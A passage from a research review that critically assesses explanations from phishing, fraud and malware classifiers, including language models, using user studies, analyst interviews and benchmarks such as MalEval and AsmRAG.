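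Participants therefore did better than the assistant, so they did not simply copy it. In 14 cases they corrected a mistake after talking to it, in 3 they abandoned a right answer for its wrong one, and in 8 they ignored correct advice. These are good results, but 22 of the 34 participants had PhDs, and the results cover only about 100 judgements made with the assistant. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the verdicts, because 98% of the assistant's answers referred to specific parts of the email.

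Both experiments provide little evidence about the more dangerous error, in which the AI labels a phishing email safe and gives a plausible reason. The wrong verdict in Cau and colleagues' study was a false alarm, and the assistant in Tariq and colleagues' study detected every phishing email when tested alone. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) deliberately included such errors, with justifications that fitted the malicious emails, but its participants were security analysts.

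### How often the explanations are wrong

When a detector flags a genuine email, its explanation supports a false conclusion. Without scan results, GPT-4o flagged about 74 of the 2,000 genuine emails in the APOLLO test, or 3.7%. Most email people receive is genuine, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If one email in 100 is phishing and the rates stay the same, there will be about 37 false alarms for every 10 phishing emails caught, each with a fluent warning.

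Cohen (2025), in *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis*, built a system that runs a small language model inside the browser. The system reads a page's code, opens the page in an isolated frame and records the page's behavior. The model then gives a verdict and an explanation. Experts rated 90% of a sample of these explanations correct and sufficient, 8% partially correct and 2% incorrect.

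This is a good result for such a small model, and the evidence it receives probably helps. But the ratings don't measure faithfulness, and an ordinary user can't tell which explanations belong to the other 10%.

Rashid, Ranaweera and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers*, judged the correctness of language models' explanations by comparing them with attributions for conventional classifiers trained on the same task. They report that most of the explanations align with the attributions. Such agreement suggests that an explanation names features useful for detecting phishing, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the language model that wrote it, because the attributions belong to different models.

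*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* used its masking test on 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails to compare the words that influenced each verdict with those that influenced its rationale. A score of 1 means the two align completely.

| Model | Alignment on phishing emails | Phishing caught | Genuine emails passed |
|---|---|---|---|
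| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.12 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The two models whose rationales aligned best with their verdicts missed most of the phishing emails. Three models and 40 emails are too few to establish a general trade-off between alignment and detection, but the result shows that alignment between verdict and rationale doesn't indicate whether the verdict is right.

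One of the phishing emails was a customer survey that falsely claimed to be from Chase Bank. Llama 2 classified it as legitimate, with the explanation that the sender's name matched the company in the subject line and the link led to a secure website. Its alignment score was 0.991. The other two models, whose explanations mentioned that the sender's address didn't belong to Chase, scored 0.900 and 0.285. A user who saw only the Llama 2 explanation would have a specific, readable and self-consistent reason to click on a phishing link.

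### Four misreadings

A reader may mistake a feature's weight for a probability. In the phishing scorer from the worked example, one set of Shapley values assigns the password form a value of 0.45. Someone could easily read this as a 45% chance that a page with a password form is phishing, but the scorer gives such a page a score of only 0.15 if its domain is old. This misreading is inferred. The APOLLO study and its follow-up could not have observed it because their warnings had no attribution scores.

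A number that a language model presents as a probability may not be a reliable one. APOLLO's model returned a percentage for every email, and Desolda and colleagues scored these percentages with log-loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. In one of the runs in which 99.9% of the labels were right, the percentages scored 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 that answering "50%" every time would score.

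Readers can also easily mistake a correlation for proof of intent. According to one of APOLLO's warnings, scammers often use new domains. That is a reason for caution, but an honest new business has a new domain too. In Cohen's system, a function named "hookKeyboard" counts as suspicious, although a page with keyboard shortcuts also has to intercept keystrokes.

This misreading appears at least in individual answers. One of Cau and colleagues' participants wrote that the link led to a site that didn't belong to Facebook and that "they will steal the information I type", although the Facebook email was apparently the genuine one. The participant predicted theft from a difference between the link's text and its address. The warnings encourage this because their template requires a sentence on the consequences of an attack.

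Readers may also mistake the absence of a warning sign for evidence of safety, and counterfactual explanations encourage this. Claude's began with phrases such as "The email would have been safe if", followed by a change such as a link whose text matched its address. At best, such an explanation describes what would change the classifier's verdict. A phishing email with matching link text is still phishing, and an attacker can easily make the change. Cau and colleagues didn't test whether people applied the explanations to later emails, so it is an inference that human readers make this mistake.

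The same error has been documented in a language model. When Desolda and colleagues simulated a brand-new attack, every scanner returned "undetected" for every address, rather than "malicious" or "harmless". Those results contain no information about whether an email is phishing, but the share of phishing emails that GPT-4o caught fell from 98.5% to 90.1%, which raised the number of misses from about 30 to about 198. The model seems to have taken the lack of detections as reassurance, and a person who saw the same scan might well do so too.

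Finally, a fluent explanation can read as though the model had investigated a link when it had not. Rashid and colleagues' prompt gave the model only a web address and one worked example. For a page on the Russian news site RT, the model answered that the address "directs to a known news website" and appeared unthreatening. It had not opened the page, and was relying on what it had learned about the name in training. Llama 2 likewise had only the email's text when it claimed that the Chase link led to a secure website.

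Readers may believe that someone has checked the link, but this is an inference. There is better evidence that confident wording influences them. In Tariq and colleagues' phishing study, a definite answer from the assistant multiplied the odds that a participant would follow it by about 4.8, and the researchers observed that people also followed confident answers that were wrong.

Letting the model express doubt might reduce this effect, but it can also lower measured accuracy. Rashid and colleagues at first let the model answer "uncertain" or "potentially phishing", and counted both as phishing. The model gave these answers for many genuine addresses on lesser-known domains, which raised false alarms. When the researchers removed the two options, accuracy improved slightly. Users of the final version get a firm answer even where the model would previously have answered "uncertain".

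## Fraud and security analysts given model explanations

Professional analysts can check an explanation against other records, so explanations might help them more than they help ordinary users. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments on payment fraud, in which the same three professional analysts reviewed transactions for an online retailer.

The retailer's classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees, and it scores each transaction from 0 to 1,000. The system approves transactions that score below 500, declines those above 617, and sends the rest to analysts, along with a few that other rules flag. Analysts therefore mostly get cases the classifier is unsure about. They see the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the card's history.

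### The first experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts 1,300 past transactions in three stages. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the transaction data. For the next 200, they also saw the classifier's score. For the last 900, they also saw an explanation from one of three methods, with 300 for each method.

The explanation methods were LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a transaction through each tree and attributes the change in the average score at each split to the feature tested there. Each explanation listed six features in ordinary language, with red for those that raised the score and green for those that lowered it.

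Without the score-only stage, nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from the score. An earlier trial with five anaesthesiologists lacked this comparison.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
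| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Jesus and colleagues had selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent, so the analysts with the score were about as accurate as a coin toss. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the 10% level the study used but not at the more common 5%.

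In the first study, accuracy was higher with each kind of explanation than with the score alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The second study wrongly reports that the first found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations. The mistake is surprising because the two papers share four authors.

The explanations also varied with the method, as they had for malware classifiers. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their six features. Only 34 of the classifier's 111 features appeared in LIME's lists, and one appeared in about 90% of the lists. The analysts rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods on whether it helped them decide faster.

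### The second experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) reran the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. They reported the results in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* and published a shorter version at the AAAI conference in 2024. They used 500 transactions in each of seven arms, and no analyst saw a transaction they had reviewed before. Five arms matched those of the first experiment. In the other two, the explanations listed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

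They also made three changes to the task. The share of fraud was 15%, the actual rate among reviewed transactions. Analysts could escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work. And the main measure was no longer accuracy but "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

PDR = [ Σ (β + δλ)·v over declined genuine purchases + Σ α·v over approved frauds ] / Σ (1 + λ)·v over all genuine purchases.

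Here v is the value of a transaction, and λ is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of v, which Amarasinghe and colleagues set at 3. The chance of losing the sale after a wrong refusal, β, is 0.5, and the chance of losing the customer, δ, is 0.1. Refusing a genuine $100 purchase therefore costs 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80. The cost of a missed fraud, α, is three times its value, so approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. (The paper sets α to −3, which in its printed formula would turn missed fraud into a gain, but the text makes the intended cost clear.)

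The metric treats escalated transactions as correct decisions, but each one adds ten minutes to the decision time.

| Analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
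| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

Seeing the model's score made analysts significantly more accurate and significantly faster, by 28 seconds per transaction, but did not significantly reduce regret. Adding explanations did not significantly improve regret or accuracy over the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by about 16 and 14 seconds respectively.

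Much of the time saved by the score probably came from fewer escalations. Analysts escalated 5.9% of transactions with the data alone and 2.2% with the score. At ten minutes per escalation, that difference accounts for about 22 seconds per transaction, so the analysts' own reviews may have been only about 6 seconds faster. By the same calculation, escalations account for about 6 of the 16 extra seconds with TreeSHAP, although escalation rates with and without explanations did not differ significantly.

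### Higher accuracy at a higher cost

Because 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, someone who approved all of them would be right 85% of the time. That is more accurate than the analysts were in any of the seven arms, but it would catch no fraud, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well the analysts did their job.

LIME is the clearest example of the problem, with both the highest accuracy and the highest regret. If 15 of 100 transactions worth $100 each were fraudulent, then at the error rates in the table, analysts with only the score would miss 7.6 frauds and refuse 10.2 genuine purchases, at a cost of about $3,100. With LIME, they would make fewer mistakes in total, missing 9.2 frauds and refusing 6.8 genuine purchases, but the cost would rise to about $3,300.

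The score improved the analysts' accuracy because they refused fewer genuine customers, a mistake that costs less than missing fraud. They caught nearly the same share of fraud with and without the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the cost weights partly from conversations with the analysts, so the exact figures are uncertain. But they tried a range of other values for each weight, and no combination produced a significant difference in regret between arms.

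### Why the two studies disagree about the score

The score reduced accuracy in the first experiment and improved it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to the experimental design, especially the artificial 50% fraud rate and the use of accuracy as the metric.

The published figures support only part of this. If the analysts had made the same kinds of errors in the first experiment but with a 15% fraud rate, their accuracy would have been 77% with the data alone, between 78% and 80% with the explanations, and 72% with the score alone. The data alone would no longer have come first, but the score alone would still have come last. The score alone would also have had the highest regret under the second study's cost weights, assuming transactions of equal value.

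The arithmetic effect of changing the fraud rate and metric doesn't explain why the score helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. The analysts must also have behaved differently. They refused more genuine purchases with the score than without it in the first experiment, and fewer in the second.

One possible reason, which Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, is that a sample with far more fraud than the analysts expected impaired their judgement. By the second experiment, the analysts had also had more practice with the system and could escalate difficult cases. The first result may also have been partly chance, given its p-value and the 200 transactions in each of the two arms. Too much changed at once to separate these causes.

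The two studies disagree less about explanations than the second paper claims. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone in either study. The second experiment adds a larger sample, a more relevant measure of success and a comparison with meaningless explanations.

The experiment is small for ruling out an effect. Analysts caught ten percentage points less of the fraud with the real explanations than with the score alone, but each arm contained about 75 frauds, so the difference is about eight transactions. The drop was not statistically significant, though it would matter to the retailer if it were real. The paper reports statistical power only for decision time, so it doesn't show how large an improvement in regret the experiment could have missed.

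Another weakness is that the analysts saw TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant features last. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by then, which could be why the random features slowed them less than TreeSHAP did.

The results also cover only borderline cases, and an explanation of why the classifier gave a middling score may be less useful than an explanation of why it gave a very high or very low one.

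### Confidence rose anyway

After each decision in the second experiment, the analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating, "I'm sure", for 12% of decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, the share was 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. Analysts were most confident with LIME, which also had the highest regret, although the differences in regret could be due to chance.

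The analysts noticed when an explanation made no sense. When it listed random and irrelevant features, their confidence fell back to about the same level as with the score alone. They also rated the available information as worse than when they had no explanation, even though they could see the same data and score. But this made no measurable difference to their decisions, and their regret was about the same as with the real explanations.

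In interviews afterwards, the analysts described different ways of using the lists. One would stop consulting them if they didn't make sense, which made reviewing faster. Another read them carefully and double-checked them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that this checking accounts for some of the extra time and that analysts might not do it in ordinary work.

### What security staff say about explanations

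Research on security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, mostly records what staff say they want. It provides little evidence about whether explanations improve their decisions.

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Only two were security analysts by job title. Seven were managers, and the others were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester, who attacks systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses.

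Nearly all the analysts liked the explanations they were asked about. Fifteen thought highlighted features would help, and 16 thought similar past examples would. But only three had encountered highlighted features in a security tool, so most were judging something they had not used at work.

Ten participants mentioned wanting explanations to check whether the model was correct, and nine mentioned wanting them to understand the attack. Highlighted features are better suited to checking the model, at least for someone who can recognise a bad feature. One manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but leaves the driver to work out what.

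Conventional detection rules were not always clearer. A rule, or signature, flags an item that matches a pattern someone has written, so an analyst can usually trace an alert to the rule that triggered it. But the same manager said that staff who couldn't understand a rule would find whoever wrote it.

Mink and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of six analysts at a US Navy security operations centre about two network-security tools based on machine learning. The survey found more basic usability problems, including missing documentation and inconsistent interfaces.

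For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues collected 248 survey responses and interviewed 24 analysts. Nine interviewees sorted incoming alerts, 11 investigated escalated ones, and four were senior analysts who searched for hidden threats. The researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, so the sample may overrepresent well-connected people.

The interviewees generally wanted less detail about the model than explanation methods provide. One said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". Others paid little attention to feature scores and charts when an alert first arrived. The main exception was the senior analysts, who wanted to examine the model's internals and uncertainty.

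Rastogi and colleagues summarise this as a curve in which trust rises with the amount of explanation, then falls. They built it by coding interview statements for trust and complexity and averaging the results. The curve may fairly summarise what people said, but it doesn't show that the amount of explanation people trust most also leads to the best decisions.

The distinction matters because their participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. That is reasonable if they then check the evidence, but a plausible explanation could also lead them to accept a worse classifier. In a 2020 study of bail decisions, Lakkaraju and Bastani found that domain experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust an objectionable classifier when its explanation hid the objectionable features.

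Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX, a system that adapts explanations to the analyst's role. In a simulated operations centre, analysts sorted ten alerts with basic explanations and with CORTEX. Average time per alert fell from 4.1 minutes with basic explanations to 3.3 with CORTEX. But the paper's description of the test doesn't give the number of participants or how often they reached the right verdict, so the result can't show that analysts made better decisions.

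### Information about the incident

The requests in the interviews are fairly consistent. Analysts wanted help with investigating and responding to the incident, for which feature weights are of limited use. They asked for:

- known signs of an attack, such as a domain used in an earlier phishing campaign
- facts about their own organisation, such as how important the affected machine is and what its user normally does
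- links between alerts, preferably on a timeline, to show whether several alerts belong to one attack
- similar past incidents, and how colleagues had handled them
- immediate next steps, such as which addresses to block.

The fraud analysts similarly wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier transactions and whether the reasons matched their team's usual practice. One asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

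Some practitioners had reservations about tools suggesting actions. A manager in Mink and colleagues' study said that his organisation already had approved procedures, which a tool's advice might contradict. Another warned that specific advice is riskier than a general explanation, because someone may act on it when it is wrong.

Most of these requests concern an item's true label or behaviour and have little to do with the basis for the model's decision. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failed login by a user named "admin". A conventional explanation highlights parts of the log entry, such as "failed password" and "admin". The explanation they prefer states that the same address has tried to log in to several machines, that "admin" isn't a valid user on this one, and that the pattern matches a known attack campaign.

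The second version is much more useful to an investigator, who can check each statement, but a developer trying to find a fault in the model would still need the attributions.

Information of this kind can also be wrong, and a fluent summary makes errors easy to miss. In another of the paper's illustrations, three log entries record one failed login, a successful switch to the administrator account and an outgoing connection. The suggested explanation describes an attack that begins with "initial brute-force access". A brute-force attack tries many passwords, but the log has a single failed attempt and doesn't show the attacker getting in. The explanation also classifies the sequence as an attack that uses the Windows command shell, although the commands in the log are from a Unix-type system. An analyst who read the three entries could catch both errors, but the summary is meant to save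 analysts from piecing the entries together.

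## Written explanations of malware by language models

The analysts in those studies cared more about what an attacker had done than about which features had changed a score. Language models can now describe what the code does in every file a malware analysis service receives. How much a reader can learn about a verdict from that description depends on which system reached the verdict.

### Two designs

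In one design, a single model reads the file and returns both a verdict and a rationale. APOLLO and Microsoft's phishing triage agent do this for emails. The rationale may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but it at least comes from the same model.

In the other design, one system flags the file and a second model describes it, so the description doesn't explain the first system's verdict. Suppose a classifier flags a packed installer because the string "QQSV" is missing. A language model that reads the installer might report that the program contacts a server and changes system settings. Even if that report is accurate, the reader won't learn from it why the classifier flagged the installer.

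Such a description can still be valuable to an investigator, especially if the second model wrote it without knowing the verdict.

The same text can belong to both designs. Code Insight, a language-model tool on VirusTotal, gives its own verdict and a description of the file alongside the antivirus engines' verdicts. The description is a rationale for Code Insight's verdict, but a reader who uses it to explain an engine's verdict is relying on a different model's account of the file.

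### How Code Insight reads a program

Code Insight began in early 2023 with short PowerShell scripts and gradually took on other formats. Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025), in *Reversing at Scale*, describe its extension to Mach-O binaries, the compiled programs that run on Macs and iPhones. VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day and eventually wants Code Insight to assess all of them, so the analysis has to be quick. It has three steps:

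1. Binary Ninja, a tool for analysing compiled programs, translates the machine code into a more readable form.
2. The pipeline keeps the program's entry points, its main imported and exported functions, relevant text strings and summaries of selected functions. It discards the rest.
3. Google's Gemini model receives this extract in a single call and writes a verdict and a short summary.

In the Mach-O test, Gemini received no antivirus results or other information from outside the file, so it could not repeat what the engines had found. But it also could not describe code that the second step had discarded. A summary that describes no malicious behavior is therefore weaker evidence than one that describes a specific malicious action.

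### One day of Mac and iPhone programs

On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal received 9,981 Mach-O binaries for the first time. Of these, 67 were flagged by at least one antivirus engine and 164 by Code Insight.

Code Insight judged at least 33 of the engines' 67 detections harmless, of which 30 were mistakes by Microsoft's engine and three were ClamAV detections. It can therefore have agreed with the engines on at most 34 files, so at least 130 of its 164 detections were files that no engine had flagged. Quintero and colleagues put that number at "nearly 100". They may have subtracted 67 from 164, which is correct only if Code Insight flagged everything the engines did.

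They don't report how many of those 130 or more files were malicious. Many were adware, licence-key generators, game cheats or tools with excessive privileges, and manual analysis confirmed several cases of real malware. Without a count, nobody can calculate how often Code Insight's "malicious" verdicts were right. The test also gives no estimate of how much malware both Code Insight and the engines missed among the nearly 9,800 remaining files.

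The 30 Microsoft files are the best evidence in Code Insight's favour. Microsoft reviewed them, agreed that its engine was wrong and corrected its signatures on 31 October, and it had no obvious reason to admit a mistake it hadn't made.

The three ClamAV files are harder to score. ClamAV had labelled them "CrackedTool", a name it uses for software signed by certain unofficial app markets. Quintero and colleagues accept that the label is correct under ClamAV's policy, but credit Code Insight with recognising that the programs did nothing inherently malicious. Yet they consider many of Code Insight's detections of key generators and game cheats useful. A description of the code can't settle whether pirated software counts as malware, because that is a matter of policy.

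### A right description with a wrong verdict

One of the confirmed cases was a Mac program that downloaded a script from a remote server, ran it, and uploaded an archive of data from the computer. Code Insight described each step, and a manual analysis confirmed every detail. No engine flagged the program on the first day, but three did nine days later, and eleven had by 28 October.

The other was an add-on for jailbroken iPhones (phones whose owners have removed Apple's restrictions) that claimed to unlock paid features in Adobe Lightroom. A human expert found that it also displayed a fake login prompt and sent the stolen passwords through the messaging service Telegram. Quintero and colleagues credit Code Insight with finding the fake prompt, but the summary they quote is less definite. It mentions a "custom UI overlay" and a link to a Telegram channel, and concludes that the file is consistent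 with "piracy, credential theft, or phishing". The summary was a very good lead, since no engine had flagged the file even by 3 November, but the expert still had to establish which of those possibilities was true.

Code Insight wrongly classified a component of Hopper, a legitimate tool for analysing programs, as malicious. The component lets other software send commands to Hopper. Code Insight accurately described the component's persistent communication, message format and command handlers, but Quintero and colleagues explain that it mistook a legitimate server for a channel through which an attacker controls a computer.

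Of the three kinds of ground truth, Code Insight got the component's behaviour right but its label wrong. An analyst could check every sentence of the description against the code, find no errors and still reach the wrong conclusion. To correct the verdict, the analyst would need to know the component's purpose, which the code alone may not reveal.

### Why did three engines flag a Flash game?

VirusTotal's *Uncovering a Colombian Malware Campaign with AI Code Analysis* (2025) describes two earlier disagreements. In the first, 3 of 63 antivirus engines had flagged a file in the old Flash format. Code Insight identified it as a 3D game with a level editor and found no malicious behaviour, but noted that it used disguised code and encryption and collected details about the system. Malware does these things too, but games may do them to prevent copying or tampering.

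VirusTotal's conclusion that "now we know why it looked suspicious in the first place" doesn't follow, because Code Insight had analyzed the game, not the three engines' detection logic. The engines' detection names referred to known patterns in Flash files and an old software vulnerability, and neither is obviously the same as encryption or disguised code. Code Insight had found properties that could make a game look suspicious, but only the vendors could establish which, if any, had triggered their detections. VirusTotal also reports no separate check that the game was harmless.

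The second file was an SVG, an image format that can contain code. No engine had flagged it. According to Code Insight, it displayed a fake web page of the Colombian justice system with a progress bar while making the browser download a malicious archive. VirusTotal opened the file in a controlled environment and saw the page exactly as described.

The description was also useful because people could search it. A search for SVG files with "Colombian" in their Code Insight reports found 44, all part of the same campaign and undetected by the engines. The attackers had varied the code from file to file but left the same Spanish comments. VirusTotal wrote a simple rule for those comments, which matched 523 files from the previous year. VirusTotal doesn't say that anyone checked all 523, but the investigation got much further than a list of feature weights would have allowed.

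### An explanation that helped overturn a label

Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Label* (2025) describes a similar success with the second design. The security company's detector had flagged a Windows program that first appeared on VirusTotal on 18 May 2023. Only about 6% of vendors (roughly four of 70 engines) also flagged it, so the detection looked like a false positive.

The company had a separate system that describes programs from their code and from what happens when it tries to run them. The description began with the claim that the program downloads shellcode from a remote server and executes it. Shellcode is a small piece of machine code that attackers often use to take control of a computer. The machine-learning team investigated, concluded that the detector was right and asked VirusTotal for a rescan on 7 May 2025. VirusTotal now labels the file as Cobalt Strike, a commercial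 tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use.

There is a good argument for using explanations this way, because consensus labels are sometimes wrong, as AndroTruth showed for malware families. A developer who trusts them may retrain a detector that was right, so that the next version misses the malware. Nobody can investigate every disagreement between detector and labels by hand, but descriptions that take little effort to produce can help experts choose which ones to examine and what to look for. The descriptions don't have to be faithful to the detector for this purpose, as long as someone checks their claims about the file.

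How well this example supports the argument depends on how Palo Alto Networks checked the result. The company says its team "independently" validated it by verifying the program's behaviour, but doesn't say whether the team recovered the shellcode, observed the download or traced the server. It also doesn't say whether the system that wrote the description had been given the detector's verdict.

The description makes one strong claim, that the program downloads and runs shellcode, which few legitimate programs do. Its many weaker claims include a missing signature, signs of packing and a failed attempt to decompile the program, all of which also occur with some harmless software. The company says this about packing earlier in the article.

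The rescan is less independent than it looks. It would have used the vendors' current signatures, so some new detections could reflect two years of updates, and some vendors may have acted on the company's findings. The earlier "consensus" was also fairly weak, since a file with four detections counts as neither benign nor malicious under the rule that Joyce and colleagues used for EMBER2024.

The file may well be malicious, but this is a single success that Palo Alto Networks, which sells the product, chose and reported. A system that wrote equally incriminating descriptions of harmless packed programs would also have produced this success. The company does not report how many times an explanation supported a wrong verdict.

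### Comparing the text with expert reports

In *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* (2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues tried to measure the accuracy of language models' malware explanations on a larger sample. They built MalEval, a benchmark of 230 malicious Android apps and 25 benign ones. Its ground truth comes from 62 reports by experts at security companies. GPT-5 converted these reports into a standard form, and four researchers with PhD-level expertise checked the results and corrected 28 errors.

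Each piece of evidence is a triplet of an action, an asset and a target, such as "steal", "credentials" and "social app". A model under test first summarises the app's functions and ranks them by how sensitive they look. It then writes a report in the same triplets from the highest-ranked functions. The match between a triplet from the model and one from the experts is

S = 0.6 × action + 0.3 × asset + 0.1 × target,

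where each term is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. A score of at least 0.8 counts as correct. The action and the asset together give 0.9, and no other pair reaches 0.8, so the target makes no difference. A model that says an app sends stolen passwords to an advertising network, when they really go to the attacker's server, gets full credit.

| Model | Evidence F1 | Behaviour F1 | Cited code supports the claim | Benign apps cleared | Malware still flagged |
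|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 40.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.4% | 49.9% | 77.5% | 59.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.8% | 54.7% | 82.7% | 45.8% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.6% | 61.3% | 87.5% | 60.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.1% | 55.0% | 69.4% | 36.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2% | 67.0% | 92.1% | 47.8% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0% | 60.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% | 89.7% |

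Three other language models judged whether the cited code supported each claim. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 92.1%, but its evidence matched the experts' with an F1 of only 24.2%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models understand individual functions but fail to combine them into an account of the attack. In one case, a model reported encryption and a hidden download, probably correctly, but missed the fake banking pages and the theft of financial data that made the app a banking trojan.

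Some of the gap may come from the ground truth. The experts' reports usually describe a malware family, and the same report can be used for several different files. A model scores lower if it correctly describes something the report omits, or if it leaves out behaviour that the report lists but the file doesn't have. The models were also given only code, and 41 of the 230 malicious apps were packed. The low evidence scores therefore don't mean that 70% or more of what the models wrote was false. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

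The figures for benign apps are more worrying. Zheng and colleagues included these apps to simulate false alarms that an analyst would have to dismiss, and six of the seven models correctly identified no more than 60% of them as benign. When a model misclassified one, its explanation could make ordinary code sound malicious. In one report, a model described Android's standard scheduler for background jobs as a channel for an attacker's commands, and routine checks of the phone's state as evidence of privacy theft.

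When also given details such as the app's package name and signing information, Gemini cleared 83.3% of benign apps, up from 47.8%, and Claude cleared 100%, up from 88%. The models' evidence scores changed little or inconsistently, so their reasons did not improve to match their verdicts. The accuracy of a verdict is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the explanation that comes with it.

### Comparing the text with the code

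Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, reports much higher accuracy, using a different kind of ground truth. AsmRAG splits a Windows program into functions and looks up the most similar functions in a library taken from known malicious and benign files. Each function gets a score:

α = (total similarity to malicious neighbours) / (total similarity to all neighbours).

AsmRAG flags each function whose α exceeds 0.70, and classifies the program as malicious if it flags more than 15% of the functions. It then selects one flagged function that strongly resembles others from the same malware family. The language model GPT-OSS 20B receives this function and its closest known match, and explains the logic they share.

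This is a version of the second design, although the explanation is more closely connected to the verdict than in Palo Alto Networks' system. The verdict depends on the number of flagged functions, and the explanation covers only one of them. The explaining model also works from a pair of functions that the system has already matched.

To check the explanations, Karbab split those for 500 malicious programs into 2,148 claims. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each claim with the code of the two functions three times, and the majority rating counted. The model rated 91.1% of the claims supported, 6.3% partly supported and 2.6% unsupported.

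| Type of claim | Number | Supported | Partly | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical (registers, constants, loops) | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Structural (layout of the code, system calls) | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behavioural (role in the attack) | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |

(The rows add up to 92.1%, 5.6% and 2.3%, slightly better than the reported totals.)

Half the claims are mechanical, and the model almost never got these wrong. Fewer of the behavioural claims were fully supported, and these matter most to someone deciding what to do about a file. A "partly supported" claim holds for the known malware but has only weak support in the file under investigation, so the explanation may be attributing an old threat's behaviour to a new file.

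The judging was fairly careful. A reverse engineer with 11 years' experience independently rated 200 of the claims, and only three of the disagreements with Claude were between "supported" and "unsupported". In a separate check on programs whose source code was available, a script searched the code for the algorithms and constants that the explanations mentioned and could not find 11 of 527 (2.1%). A typical error was to call a home-made checksum "CRC-32", which is the name of a standard one.

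The 91.1% is reasonable evidence that these explanations match the code they describe, but it doesn't measure whether that code is the most important part of the program or whether the program is malicious. In MalEval too, language-model judges mostly agreed that the cited code supported the claims, even where the evidence differed greatly from the evidence experts chose. Karbab didn't compare its explanations with expert reports, so the explanations could have the same weakness.

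### Does extra reading material help?

AsmRAG retrieves similar code for its language model, while other systems retrieve text, such as descriptions of known malware and attack techniques. Ng and Milani Fard (2026) conclude in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* that retrieving such text frequently makes explanations worse. They asked three language models to explain 1,702 VirusTotal reports, with and without passages retrieved from a collection of 26 documents.

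The concern is plausible, because a model that reads a general description of ransomware alongside a report on one particular file might mix the two. But the experiment can't show that this happened, because the ground truth was what GPT-5.1 wrote without retrieval, and the measure, BERTScore, rates how similar two texts are in meaning. No expert judged whether any of the explanations was correct.

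| Model | No retrieval | Smaller retrieval model | Larger retrieval model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.8407 | 0.8184 | 0.8493 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8617 | 0.8583 | 0.8582 |
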